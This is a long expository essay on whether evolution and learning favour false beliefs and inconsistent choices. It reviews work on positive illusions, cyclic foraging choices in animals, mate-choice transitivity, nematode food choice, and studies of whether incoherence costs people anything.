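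Some evidence suggests that people's beliefs are distorted, not only their choices about how to act. In experiments that Haselton and Nettle describe, John Neuhoff and colleagues moved loudspeakers along cables. Listeners judged sounds of rising intensity to be closer than equally distant sounds of falling intensity. They were estimating distance, not choosing how to respond. Even if the distortion is real, it helps only by making people prepare early for things that do arrive, so it still looks like the smoke detector's false alarms.

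There may be exceptions where an error changes how other people behave. Ackerman, Shapiro and Maner suggest that a woman who underestimates a suitor's commitment may lead him to invest more in courtship than he would if her belief were accurate. But a deliberate policy of asking for more proof could have the same effect without the underestimate.

### The candidates that failed

McKay and Dennett rejected several other candidates because they were not really beliefs. For example, visitors may tremble on the glass floor of the Skywalk over the Grand Canyon even though they know it is safe. The philosopher Tamar Gendler calls the state behind such reactions an alief, an automatic association that triggers behaviour directly. An alief can conflict with a belief without making the belief false.

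Delusions might protect people in a crisis, much as a fuse protects a circuit by blowing. One musician, paralysed in a car accident, became convinced that his former partner was still faithful to him, although she had cut off contact and begun another relationship. His psychiatrist thought the delusion protected him from overwhelming depression. But he also had severe head injuries, which may have caused the delusion, and a belief that relieves misery does not necessarily increase reproductive success.

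Belief in gods who punish wrongdoing might stop people from cheating when they would probably get caught. Students who heard that someone had seen a ghost in the testing room were less willing to cheat. In another experiment, people gave more money to a stranger after unscrambling sentences containing religious words. Secular words such as "civic" and "contract" had a similar effect, so it was unclear whether belief in a supernatural watcher was responsible. McKay and Dennett also noted that accurate beliefs and a careful social policy could prevent cheating just as well.

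The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others more convincingly. The little direct evidence went against this proposal. In preliminary work by McKay and two colleagues, strangers met briefly and then played a game in which they could cooperate or cheat. When players could double the stakes with one partner, they were less likely to choose people who scored high on self-deception.

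A different reason rules out placebos as an example of selection favouring false beliefs. On the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey's account, the body holds back its immune response, which uses a lot of resources, until there are signs of safety or care. Such signs were mostly reliable in the past, so a sugar pill triggers a system that evolved to respond to true information.

### Positive illusions

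McKay and Dennett kept one candidate, positive illusions, which are unrealistically favourable views of one's own qualities, one's control over events, and the future. Most people think they are better than average on almost any trait that is desirable and hard to measure. People also tend to see their families this way. In one study, 95% of people rated their partner above the average partner on intelligence, attractiveness, warmth and humour. In another, 86% of parents credited their children with more good qualities than the average child has, and 82% with fewer bad ones. Parents with stronger illusions were more satisfied with parenthood. McKay and Dennett suggest that these illusions keep couples together and encourage them to care for their children.

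Their most striking health evidence comes from a study of gay men who had received an AIDS diagnosis about a year earlier. The data were collected in the late 1980s, and two thirds of the men had died by the end of the study. Men who scored high on realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months earlier than those who scored low, even after the researchers controlled for age, time since diagnosis, self-reported health and number of symptoms. The explanation may be that optimism reduces the body's response to stress. Another study found that healthy adults with inflated views of themselves had lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol and smaller cardiovascular reactions to stress.

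These findings are correlations. Men who sensed they were deteriorating faster may have become more accepting of death, and the controls may not have captured everything they noticed. The study also measured survival, whereas McKay and Dennett judge delusions by their effect on reproduction.

The evidence on performance is also mixed. The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people who judged their abilities accurately would rarely fail but would not make the extra effort needed to surpass themselves. If so, someone might need to expect gold to win silver, and the false belief would be useful. But work by Carol Dweck and colleagues suggests that flattery can backfire. Students did worse after being told they were especially intelligent, whereas students who learned to see intelligence as something they could develop got better grades, and that belief may well be true.

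### The critics and the reply

Some apparent illusions may not be errors. Cokely and Feltz, in *Adaptive diversity and misbelief*, point out that a small number of drivers cause most accidents. If ten drivers in a hundred have five accidents each and the rest have none, the average is half an accident and 90% of drivers are better than average. McKay and Dennett accept the point about driving, but reply that people also tend to rate themselves above average on symmetrically distributed traits, where a large majority cannot be above the mean.

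Positive illusions might be real and still be by-products. Marcus, in *10,000 Just so stories can't all be wrong*, attributes them to general habits of clinging to existing beliefs and scrutinising unwelcome evidence more harshly. Smokers dismiss research on the dangers of smoking, but students are just as selective about studies of capital punishment, which have no bearing on their own health or talents. McKay and Dennett reply that the benefits of positive illusions might have helped these general habits to survive. This is possible, but even then selection may not have produced the illusions specifically.

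Millikan (2010), in *It is likely misbelief never has a function*, doubts that even positive illusions pass the tests. An error can be common and useful without being common because it is useful. It is also hard to tell which effects natural selection would favour. A hopeful patient may live a few months longer, but a terminally ill person who depends on relatives for care might pass on more genes by dying sooner, if the relatives then had more to give to others. Millikan also asks why selection would make up for weak motivation with false beliefs instead of strengthening the motivation.

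McKay and Dennett agree that usefulness alone does not show that something is an adaptation. They answer the question about motivation by noting that evolution often compensates for one flaw with another, perhaps because some constraint prevents a direct repair. But they do not identify a constraint that would make false confidence easier to evolve than greater effort, so the objection stands.

Wilson and Lynn (2010), in *Adaptive misbeliefs are pervasive, but the case for positive illusions is weak*, challenge the evidence. They cite a review of more than 15,000 studies, which found that self-esteem had little relation to success with other people and no consistent relation to smoking or to alcohol and drug abuse. They also cite a nine-year study of more than a thousand patients with advanced head and neck cancer, in which hopeful patients lived no longer than those who said they were losing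 hope. McKay and Dennett reply to the first point that self-esteem covers several different things and that only a moderate degree of illusion should help, but they do not answer the cancer study. That study is a serious problem for any general claim that optimism prolongs life, though it does not directly test the result for AIDS.

Wilson and Lynn think useful misbeliefs are nevertheless common, because cultures spread falsehoods that motivate their members. For example, people may fight harder if they believe their enemies feel no compassion even for each other. McKay and Dennett respond that such a belief may benefit a ruler, or simply spread well, without benefiting the believer or the group. They concede that religious beliefs may turn out to be misbeliefs that evolved through culture. They also maintain that any useful misbelief depends on a broad background of true beliefs.

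### False beliefs and incoherent beliefs

Even a clear case of useful misbelief would not show that selection favours incoherence. Suppose a runner has a 30% chance of beating four rivals but believes the chance is 80%. If the runner gives the rivals a combined 20% chance, and trains and bets accordingly, these credences obey the probability axioms. The runner would pay up to $0.80 for a ticket worth $1 if the runner wins, and would lose $0.50 on average at that price. But the ticket makes a profit if the runner wins, so it is not a Dutch book. The animal that turns an accurate 5% into 84% is also coherent, provided it gives a 16% chance to there being no predator.

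People's positive illusions can also conflict with each other's without making anyone incoherent. If 95% of people think their partner is more attractive than most, some of them must be wrong, but each person's beliefs may still be fully consistent.

Incoherence arises when the flattering belief coexists with accurate ones. If the runner has studied the rivals and correctly gives them a combined 70% chance of winning, the credences for the five possible winners add up to 150%. The runner may also use different estimates for different decisions, such as 80% when training and 30% when betting. A bookmaker who could get the runner to use each estimate in turn could sell the runner a ticket for $0.80, buy it back for $0.30, and make $0.50 whoever won.

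If overconfidence improves training but leads to bad bets, selection might well favour a runner who is overconfident when training but not when betting, just as it might favour a forager with separate rules for eating and for darts.

Such a division may be hard to maintain, because minds learn to correct for a source that is always wrong in the same way. People who wear lenses that invert their vision are disoriented at first but adjust within days. McKay and Dennett conclude that a systematic internal falsehood can last only if the part of the mind that receives it cannot track its source or cannot adjust how much to rely on it. A useful illusion may therefore need some isolation from the rest of the mind to last, and that isolation would also allow it to contradict accurate beliefs held elsewhere.

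Some evidence suggests that minds can be divided in this way. People with Capgras delusion, who believe that an impostor has replaced someone they love, rarely report the loved one missing, and patients who claim to be Napoleon seldom try to command an army. Accurate beliefs may be guiding these decisions. Some philosophers and psychiatrists conclude instead that delusions are not beliefs. In either case, delusions occur when the mind malfunctions, so they are weak evidence of what selection favours.

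In *Adaptive self-directed misbeliefs*, Zawidzki describes patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. If an experimenter shows the word "walk" only to the right hemisphere, the patient stands up. The left hemisphere, which controls most speech, has not received the word, so when asked why they stood up, the patient gives a false reason, such as wanting a Coke, and then goes to get one. Zawidzki thinks that healthy people also misread their own motives and then act to match what they have said, because this makes them easier for others to understand and work with. People would then benefit socially from acting consistently with a false belief.

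The most relevant evidence on flattering beliefs comes from research on self-esteem. Christian Jordan and colleagues found that people who express high self-esteem but score low on indirect measures of how they feel about themselves were more narcissistic than people who scored high on both. McKay and Dennett therefore predict that useful illusions will be present at both the conscious and the unconscious level. Jordan's finding counts somewhat against the idea that divided illusions are the beneficial ones, although self-esteem is not a probability and the comparison does not show what caused what.

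Questionnaires about positive illusions also don't show whether people who have them are coherent, because people may not act on the beliefs they report. For example, a patient who refuses to believe that an illness is fatal may still write a will.

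## Whether natural selection favours consistent choices

Biologists have a reason to expect animals to choose consistently, based on fitness. If food A adds more to an animal's expected number of offspring than food B, and B adds more than C, then A must add more than C. An animal that always takes the food that adds most will therefore obey transitivity, and offering it a less valuable third food will not reverse its choice between the other two. The offspring that result from one meal are hard to count, so foraging theories often assume instead that animals maximise their rate of energy gain (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004, *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*).

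Experiments have nevertheless found animals that seem to violate these rules. *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* describes wild rufous hummingbirds choosing among flowers whose nectar varied a lot, a little or not at all. When offered two kinds, the birds preferred the one that varied less. When offered all three, they preferred the kind that varied a little, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014) mentions similar violations by honeybees, grey jays and a slime mould.

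Selection may not have perfected these animals' choices. Or the choices may be the best available, if the observer has misjudged what the animal is choosing between.

### A forager whose best choices form a cycle

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, showed that a forager can violate both rules while gaining energy as fast as possible. In their model, each type of food has an energy content e, a handling time h during which the forager can take nothing else, and a profitability e/h. Foods appear and disappear with probabilities that do not depend on what the forager eats. The forager picks one of the foods present, handles it, and then picks again from whatever is there. Its best policy is the set of choices, one for each possible combination of foods, that gives the highest long-term rate of energy gain.

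According to the University of Bristol paper *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, the result holds only if the foods present now indicate which foods will be present soon, and at least one food takes a different amount of time to handle than the others.

*The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* works through a simplified case. Food A gives 20 units of energy and takes 20 units of time to handle, which we can call minutes. B gives 8 units and takes 5 minutes, and C gives 18 units and takes 10 minutes. A and C vanish after one minute unless the forager is already handling them. B stays, and a food that is absent never appears later. The table shows how much energy the forager gains in 20 minutes, depending on which food it takes first.

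| Foods present | A first | B first | C first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20 | 32 | – | B |
| B and C | – | 32 | 34 | C |
| A and C | 20 | – | 18 | A |
| A, B and C | 20 | 32 | 34 | C |

In 20 minutes, a forager that starts with B can eat it four times, for 32 units. One that starts with C has 10 minutes left, and if B is present it can eat B twice, for a total of 34 units. Twenty minutes is long enough for the comparison because after that the forager has the same foods available whichever it took first.

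Under the best policy, the forager takes B over A, C over B, and A over C, which violates transitivity. The policy also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the forager takes A when only A and C are present but takes C when B is added.

The forager's choice between A and C depends on B because, while B is present, the forager can always gain 8/5 = 1.6 units a minute by eating it. The forager therefore gives up 1.6 units for every minute it spends on another food. After subtracting those units, A is worth 20 − 32 = −12, B is worth 8 − 8 = 0 and C is worth 18 − 16 = 2, so it should take C. When B is absent, the forager gains nothing by finishing early, so it should take A for 20 units over C for 18. The University of Bristol compares the forager to a small property developer who renovates one house at a time. Houses take different times to renovate, so the best one to buy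 now can depend on which others are for sale.

### Gintis's reply

The economist Herbert Gintis told Nature News that there was "nothing anomalous or even surprising" about these results. He argued that the choices only seem to break the rules because there are really more than three options. He said that when independence of irrelevant alternatives fails, the modeller has usually left out the probability that options will appear or disappear.

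In the example, the forager is choosing between plans for the next 20 minutes. Eating C and then B twice gives 34 units, eating B four times gives 32, eating A gives 20, and eating C and then nothing gives 18. The forager always takes the best plan available, and this ranking contains no cycle. The order of A and C seemed to reverse only because "taking C" covered two plans, one worth more than eating A and one worth less.

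Redescribing the options also made the choices of Sen's dinner guest consistent, but without limits redescription would make any behaviour count as consistent. Gintis's version is limited because a biologist can calculate, before seeing what the animal does, that the two plans beginning with C differ by 16 units of energy.

The reply therefore succeeds. McNamara and colleagues' model shows that an animal with perfectly consistent preferences between outcomes may still choose between foods in a cycle. It does not show that selection favours inconsistent preferences between outcomes.

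This also makes inconsistency harder to detect, because an observer who sees an animal take B over A, C over B and A over C must know what each choice implied for later meals before calling it inconsistent. The behavioural ecologist Tanya Latty, who found violations in a slime mould, suggested to Nature News that researchers could train animals on foods that disappear and reappear with different probabilities. If the model describes real animals, they should choose in cycles under some of these probabilities but not others.

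The options an animal will have later can also affect its choice now when its needs change over time. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, describe foragers that must avoid both starvation and predators. A place with plenty of food and many predators is a bad choice for a well-fed animal, but the animal can go there if its reserves run low. If that place will be available, the animal can feed for now somewhere very safe with little food. If not, it may have to choose a somewhat riskier place with more food to keep its reserves up. The most dangerous place can thus change the animal's choice between the other two, even if the animal never goes there.

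These explanations work only if present and future options are connected in some way. In an earlier model by Waksberg and colleagues, inconsistent choosers seemed to outcompete consistent ones without any such connection. Fawcett and colleagues object that this model left out the best decision rule because it did not let the animals take their own energy reserves into account.

### Rules that misfire in a new environment

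Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, give two explanations for animals' apparently bad decisions. One is that researchers were wrong about which decision was best because they studied too simple a setting, as with the forager above. The other is that the decisions really are bad, but come from a rule that did well where it evolved. Several rules may do equally well in that environment, and some may do very badly in a new one, such as a laboratory.

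A cyclic policy that works well in one environment can fail in another. Suppose the forager evolved where B always stays available, and an experimenter now offers it trades. It will give up A and a little energy for B, because it expects to eat B repeatedly. It will then give up a little more energy to swap B for C. If the experimenter hides B, the forager will spend energy again to swap C for A. It now has A again but less energy, so the experimenter has built a money pump. The pump works because the forager's expectation that B will stay available, which was accurate in the wild, is now false.

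Houston and colleagues illustrate their point with the matching law. An animal follows this law if it divides its responses between two sources of food in proportion to the rewards it gets from each. In *Deconstructing law of effect*, Gallistel discusses an account in which matching results from a simpler rule called melioration. Under this rule, the animal shifts towards whichever source currently yields more reward per response until the two yield the same.

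How well matching works depends on how the sources deliver rewards. Suppose one lever gives a reward on a random 20% of presses. A second lever holds at most one reward at a time. When it is empty, there is a 10% chance before each press of either lever that a new reward arrives, and it stays there until the animal collects it. An animal that tries the second lever on every other press finds a reward there 19% of the time. The second lever then receives half the presses and supplies about half the rewards, as the matching law requires. But the animal gets only 19.5 rewards per 100 presses, fewer than the 20 it would get by ignoring the second lever. It would do best to try the second lever on every eighth press, when it would find a reward there 57% of the time and collect 24.6 rewards per 100 presses across both levers.

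If both levers kept each reward available until it was collected, an animal that equalised their returns would get very nearly as much food as possible. Such a rule could therefore spread among animals that visit flowers or other sources that refill, even if it loses them food in an experiment that combines the two kinds of lever. It is uncertain whether animals follow melioration. Gallistel points out that its supporters have never been able to specify the length of time over which animals average their returns from each source.

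Melioration may even be the best strategy for an animal that does not know how its choices affect later rewards. In *Melioration as rational choice* (2013), Sims, Neth and colleagues found that a learner without prior bias would adopt melioration to maximise its long-term gain. They suggest that many choices researchers have called irrational are the best possible under uncertainty.

How animals learn the value of food bears more directly on inconsistent choices than the matching law, which shows only that a rule can fail to maximise. In experiments that Fawcett and colleagues review, birds, insects and fish preferred a food source they had learned about when hungry to one they had learned about when well fed, even when the two were equally profitable. In one study, the preference held even when the other source was more profitable. Such an animal could rank the same two sources in opposite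 orders, depending on how hungry it was when it learned about each.

Evolutionary simulations suggest why selection might favour this way of learning. If good and bad periods are long, hunger indicates that conditions are bad. The best food may differ between good and bad periods, and a mistake does more harm in bad ones. An animal that cannot observe conditions directly therefore benefits from giving more weight to what it learns when hungry. In a laboratory, an animal's hunger depends on the experimenter's feeding schedule, which may be unrelated to which food is better.

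A similar explanation may apply to contrast effects. Honeybees that have learned to expect a 50% sugar solution are more likely to abandon a 20% solution than bees that have only had 20%. In a changing environment, past conditions help to predict future ones, so it can make sense to treat the same food differently after different experiences. Laboratory procedures usually remove this connection between past and future. Researchers have found contrast effects in honeybees, bumblebees, starlings and various mammals, but not in goldfish, toads, pond turtles, chickens or pigeons. Fawcett and colleagues predict that many biases of this kind will be strongest in species adapted to strongly fluctuating environments. Testing that prediction would help to distinguish their explanation from one invented after the fact to fit each bias.

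Even a choice between two foods side by side may be unnatural for a wild animal. Latty told Nature News that wild animals rarely have all their options available at once. They mostly decide whether to eat what they have found or keep looking, and a rule that suits that decision may work badly when an experimenter presents several foods together.

### Starlings, hunger and decoys

Human subjects can learn about their options from instructions, but animals have to experience them. Schuck-Paim and colleagues realised that this experience can change how hungry an animal is, and tested whether hunger could explain apparent inconsistencies in European starlings' choices.

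The birds chose between a larger amount of food after a longer delay and a smaller amount after a shorter delay. Both options gave 0.5 units of food per second of delay. The researchers then added one of two decoys, inferior options that gave 0.25 units per second. If a decoy changed a bird's preference between the two main options, that change would seem to violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. But one decoy gave a larger meal than the other. Trials were 60 seconds apart, so the birds that had this decoy ate more over a session.

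To separate the two effects, the researchers first removed the decoys and gave the birds extra food to imitate the difference in intake. The birds preferred the larger amount more strongly when they had eaten less (p < 0.008), so hunger alone could change the preference.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues then trained two groups of six starlings with the decoys. They did not control how much the first group ate. In that group, preference for the larger amount again tended to be stronger with the decoy that provided less food (p = 0.06). It also rose faster during a session with that decoy (p = 0.006), as expected if a difference in hunger was building up. The researchers gave the other group extra food to make up the difference in intake, and detected no effect of the decoy (p = 0.68).

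With so few birds, the last result does not rule out a small decoy effect. Still, the birds' preference changed when only their intake changed, and did not detectably change when only the decoys changed, so hunger is the simpler explanation. If hunger is the cause, the choices can still count as consistent, much as in Gintis's reply, because the same meal affects a starling's survival differently when it is hungry than when it is full.

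Hunger may also affect how consistent an animal's choices are. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, monkeys chose between pairs of foods. One monkey, Ada, made choices that formed several cycles when she was sated. A full monkey loses little by taking the worse of two foods, so inconsistency may do the least harm when an animal is sated.

### Fruit flies and fish choosing mates

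Mate choice can greatly affect fitness, so selection should act strongly on it. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) gave male fruit flies a choice between females from ten inbred lines. Females of the same line are genetically identical, so the researchers could repeat each comparison with different males. They tested all 45 pairs of lines, then checked every set of three lines for cycles.

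Three pairwise choices can come out in eight ways, and six of these are transitive, so even random choices would be transitive 75% of the time. The researchers reported that 95% of the sets of three choices were transitive in one strain of males, both in the first experiment and when they repeated it, and 99% in an unrelated strain. The males' choices remained transitive in the dark, and also when a mutation impaired their ability to detect the females' chemical signals.

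These figures describe groups, because each male chose only once. Individuals with consistent but different preferences can produce a cycle in the majority's choices, and a consistent majority can include inconsistent individuals. Arbuthnott and colleagues think the similarity between the two strains makes the group result a good guide to individuals, but they did not test any male on three pairs.

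*Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* reports an experiment that tested individual fish. It measured how long each female spent in front of each of two males, for all three pairs in a set of three. The choices were transitive for 19 of 20 large females and 17 of 20 small ones. The overall rate of 90% is significantly, though not far, above the 75% expected by chance.

The fly experiment gives mixed evidence that consistent choices increase fitness. Males tended to mate with the females that produced more offspring, but this correlation was significant only after the researchers removed one line, whose females were very fertile but unattractive. Females also influenced the outcome by mating more or less readily. When the researchers corrected for this, 88% of the sets of three were still transitive, but the males' choices no longer correlated with offspring number (r = 0.004).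 The consistent ranking of lines therefore partly reflects the females' behaviour, and selection on the males' preferences cannot explain all of it.

### Worms that pass an economist's test

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) tested its food choices with the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. Economists use this axiom to check whether some utility function could explain a set of purchases.

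The test compares purchases at different prices. Suppose a shopper has $8, oranges cost $2 and apples cost $1, and the shopper buys three oranges and two apples. Two oranges and three apples would have cost only $7, so the shopper apparently prefers the first basket. The prices then change to $1 for oranges and $2 for apples, and the shopper buys two oranges and three apples for $8. The first basket would now have cost only $7, so the shopper apparently prefers the second. If the shopper always wants more fruit, no utility function can explain both purchases.

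For the worms, the goods were two species of bacteria, one of which makes worms grow faster. The researchers held each worm in a tiny channel and offered it the two foods in different relative abundances, which stood in for prices. They used the electrical signals of its feeding to measure how much of each food it ate. The worms' choices passed the test, both with and without earlier experience of the foods, and a utility function that economists often use for human consumers fitted them well.

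This is evidence that consistent choice does not require a large brain or any reasoning. Katzen and colleagues also distinguish this consistency from reproductive success, and neither guarantees the other. A worm that consistently preferred the worse food would also pass the test. With only two goods, the test can detect a cycle only if two of the choices directly contradict each other. It therefore could not have revealed the kind of three-food cycle that McNamara and colleagues describe.

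The same species does worse when it chooses between smells. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, about twice as many worms went to one odour as to another when the third option was a neutral liquid. When the researchers replaced the liquid with a third odour, about twice as many worms went to the second odour as to the first, and only about 10% went to the new one. The share of worms that chose the second odour also rose, though adding an option should never make an existing one more popular.

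The study traces the reversal to sensory neurons in which one odour changes the response to another. Future availability might in principle also explain the reversal, but the neural evidence points to interference between smells. The food choices may have been more consistent because a worm that eats gets feedback about whether a food is good, whereas these worms were following smells they had not learned to associate with particular foods. However, the two studies also used different tests, so they do not establish whether feedback explains the difference.

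### Fitness, policies and single choices

The argument for consistency starts from the claim that fitness puts options in order. This is true of the foods in the forager's environment, once each has a definite effect on energy gain. It can fail when the options are types of organism that compete with one another. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* measured the relative fitness of strains in pairs. If strain i has a 10% advantage over strain k, and strain j has a 4% advantage over k, then i should have a 6% advantage over j. In several combinations the measured advantage differed from the prediction, typically by around 20 percentage points in either direction. An experiment with virus-infected yeast, *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, found that successive rounds of selection could produce a population less fit than its ancestor. In such cases, how well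 a type does depends on which others are present, so there may be no single order of fitness.

Even when each option has a definite expected number of offspring, selection may not favour the highest. In a review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, a 2018 book by the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha, Jonathan Birch explains an example from the economist Arthur Robson. Organisms of one type have either 1 or 9 offspring, with equal probability, and those of another type have either 1 or 8. A single event, such as a harsh winter, decides the outcome for every member of the first type at once, while each member of the second type has its own separate luck. Any individual would seem better off as the first type, which averages 5 offspring to the second's 4.5. But over one good and one bad generation, the first type multiplies by 9 × 1 = 9, while the second averages 4.5 offspring in both and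 so multiplies by 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25. Selection therefore favours organisms that choose the option with fewer expected offspring.

Okasha argues that no utility function can reconcile this preference with standard rational choice theory, although he thinks many other supposed conflicts between evolution and rationality disappear when they are redescribed. He also builds a model in which selection leads organisms to violate the independence axiom. Birch interprets the lottery case as a conflict between a gene, which does best by spreading its risks, and the individuals that carry it. Neither the book nor the review identifies an animal that chooses this way, and Birch calls for experiments.

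Where such shared risks are absent, the strongest case for consistency applies to an animal's whole policy, meaning its choice for every situation it might meet. Fawcett and colleagues point out that the axioms of rational choice apply to one-off choices, and that a choice between complete policies can count as a one-off choice. Selection acts on policies because animals inherit ways of choosing rather than separate decisions about each pair of foods. The policy that gains the most energy in the forager's environment is consistent in this sense, even though it chooses between foods in a cycle.

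However, selection can only act on policies that nervous systems can carry out. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues argue in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making* that people whose choices violate transitivity may earn more as a result, because the process that produces the violations also protects decisions from noise in the brain. The best policy for a noisy brain may therefore include inconsistencies that would remain however the options were described.

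Consistency across choices between pairs of options is the least certain. We should expect it when an option's value does not depend on what else is present, the animal's needs stay the same, and the situation resembles those in which its decision rule evolved. Mate choice in flies and food choice in worms may come close to meeting these conditions, but a three-way choice in a laboratory may not. If an animal's ancestors never faced such choices, selection had no opportunity to remove contradictions in how the animal makes them.

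## Whether experience punishes people's inconsistencies

Learning within one lifetime is also a form of selection, but it can remove an inconsistency only if the inconsistency does harm and the person notices it.

### The search for costs

Arkes and colleagues searched the academic literature on each of the main coherence requirements for evidence that violating it makes people worse off. They found 107 articles on transitivity and either money pumps or Dutch books, but none described a person whom others had continually exploited because of cyclic preferences. None of 200 publications on independence of irrelevant alternatives showed that violating it made people worse off.

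Hundreds of studies examine framing, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes appear as gains or losses. Only a few, on negotiation, came close to measuring whether framing hurts people, because the number of deals students reached could affect their course grade. In those studies, negotiators who thought in terms of losses usually reached fewer deals but sometimes made larger combined profits.

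Arkes and colleagues also asked about 1,000 researchers on a professional mailing list for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. Respondents suggested ten studies, and only one seemed to deserve a closer look. Its participants placed hypothetical bets as if two events together were more probable than one of them alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found much the same when people bet real money, but neither study tested whether people would keep betting this way after a trader exploited them.

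Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that the searches do not establish that incoherence is harmless. Many researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to measure, and any who looked for it and found none may have had trouble publishing.

### When a trader exploits the inconsistency

The best evidence on learning comes from preference reversals like that of the lottery player, who chose one lottery but put a higher price on the other. In a classic pair, the first gamble has a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. The second has an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. Their expected values are nearly equal ($3.86 and $3.85). Many people would rather play the first but set a higher selling price on the second.

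Arkes and colleagues found 1,036 articles on such reversals, four of which tested what happens when someone trades against the inconsistent person for profit. In one experiment, 33% of choices were reversals at first. The rate halved after three rounds of exploitation and fell below 5% after nine. In another, a group made 55 reversals before the trading and one after three trades. In the third, all but 2 of 54 participants stopped making reversals after three rounds. In the fourth, reversals were already rare and did not become rarer, but the average loss per reversal fell by 39%.

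These experiments show that people can learn to avoid an inconsistency when it repeatedly loses them money, but the experimenters had to supply the trader who exploited it. Without such a trader, repeated play and auctions had mixed results. Reversals became much rarer over five rounds in one auction experiment, but did not decline over six rounds with real money in another study. In a third, market experience eliminated the usual reversal but made the opposite one more common.

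The harm from an inconsistency can also fall on someone else. Arkes and colleagues describe a study in which 27 judges, law professors and other legal professionals assessed rape cases that rested on a DNA match. Of these, 45% found the defendant guilty when the statistics were given as conditional probabilities, compared with 32% when equivalent statistics were given as counts of people. A defendant may go to prison because of this inconsistency, but a judge who never sees the other version has no chance to learn from it.

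### Incoherent choices that serve a purpose

Arkes and colleagues also argue that a good rule for living can produce incoherent behaviour, as with the polite dinner guest. They give another example from a version of Wason's card task, in which participants check for violations of the rule that an employee who works at the weekend gets a day off during the week. Only employees who worked at the weekend and employees who got no day off could reveal a violation. When participants played an employee, 75% chose to check exactly these two groups. When they played the employer, most checked the employees who had not worked at the weekend and those who had taken a day off.

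The employer's choice is wrong as a test of the stated rule but would catch someone taking an unearned day off. This probably doesn't count as incoherence. Participants likely understood the rule as a bargain that either side could break, and those in each role checked for the breach that would hurt them.

A study of more than 800 people provides more direct evidence that inconsistency can be profitable. Participants who violated expected utility theory, or whose preferences were inconsistent over time, earned more on average than consistent participants, even after the researchers controlled for attitudes to risk, household income and success at school. Higher earnings do not necessarily mean better choices, though, because a consistently impatient person will earn less by taking the smaller, earlier payments they prefer. Still, people who learned from earnings alone would have had no reason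 to become more consistent in these tasks.

### Economists' beliefs about cancer screening

Incoherent beliefs might harm people by being inaccurate. In *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians* (2016), Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer tested for a link between incoherence and inaccuracy by surveying 133 men, 123 of them economists, at the annual meeting of the American Economic Association. They asked the men about the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer.

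The interviewer told each man that 5% of symptom-free men in their fifties test positive and that 2.5% have the cancer. The man then estimated p, the probability of cancer given a positive test, and s, the probability of a positive test given cancer. Of every 1,000 men, 50 test positive and 25 have cancer. The men who belong to both groups therefore make up half as large a share of the first group as of the second, so p must be half of s. The measure of inconsistency was

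|log(p/s) − log(1/2)|.

Someone who answered 10% and 20% would score a perfect zero, although the published figures are 34% and 68%. The researchers measured inaccuracy using two other estimates, of a man's lifetime chances of being diagnosed with prostate cancer and of dying from it. They compared these with the published figures of 17.7% and 2.8%, again on a logarithmic scale.

Among the 125 men with both scores, the correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was practically zero (−0.042). The 24 perfectly consistent men were typically wrong by a factor of about 3.5, and the others by a factor of about 2.5, though this difference could easily be due to chance. The two least accurate men were both perfectly consistent.

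This null result rules out a strong link but not a weak one. Berg and colleagues calculate that they would have had a 96.7% chance of detecting a true correlation of one third. By the same method, they would have had only about a 20% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.22 to 0.13.

The measures also limit the conclusion. The consistency score depended on a single pair of answers, and random error in those answers would hide part of any real correlation. The two scores also drew on different abilities. A man could score well on consistency by doing arithmetic with the numbers the interviewer gave him, but he needed to know about prostate cancer to score well on accuracy. The survey therefore suggests that skill with conditional probabilities does not bring knowledge of a disease, but it does not show that a person's contradictory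 beliefs about one question are as accurate as coherent ones would be.

The men's inconsistency also did not predict whether they had taken the test. Only 46 of 128 said they had weighed the pros and cons, and a doctor's influence raised the probability of testing by 27 percentage points. If people follow their doctor without consulting their own beliefs, contradictions in those beliefs cannot affect the decision, and the outcome of the decision cannot correct them.

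### Trading coherence for accuracy

People with limited time and attention may do better with methods that sometimes give inconsistent answers. Thorstad argues in *Accuracy and Coherence* that, beyond a certain point, changes that improve the accuracy of a person's judgements or the quality of their decisions often make them less coherent.

One of his examples concerns someone choosing between three cars with automatic transmission.

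| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

A buyer who always takes the cheapest car, and looks at safety only to break a tie, has transitive preferences but would accept a much more dangerous car to save a dollar. A more sensible buyer takes the safer car when the prices differ by less than $1,000, and otherwise takes the cheaper one. This buyer chooses A over B and B over C, because the prices are close and the first car in each pair is safer. But A costs $1,200 more than C, so the buyer chooses C over A, which makes the preferences cyclic.

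The buyer could avoid the cycle by putting a price on safety. At $600 a star, A is better than B, B is better than C, and A is better than C. Comparing options this way is easy with two features but much harder with twenty. In the full paper, *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, Thorstad accepts that considering all the information every time would solve the problem, but points out that people often cannot do so.

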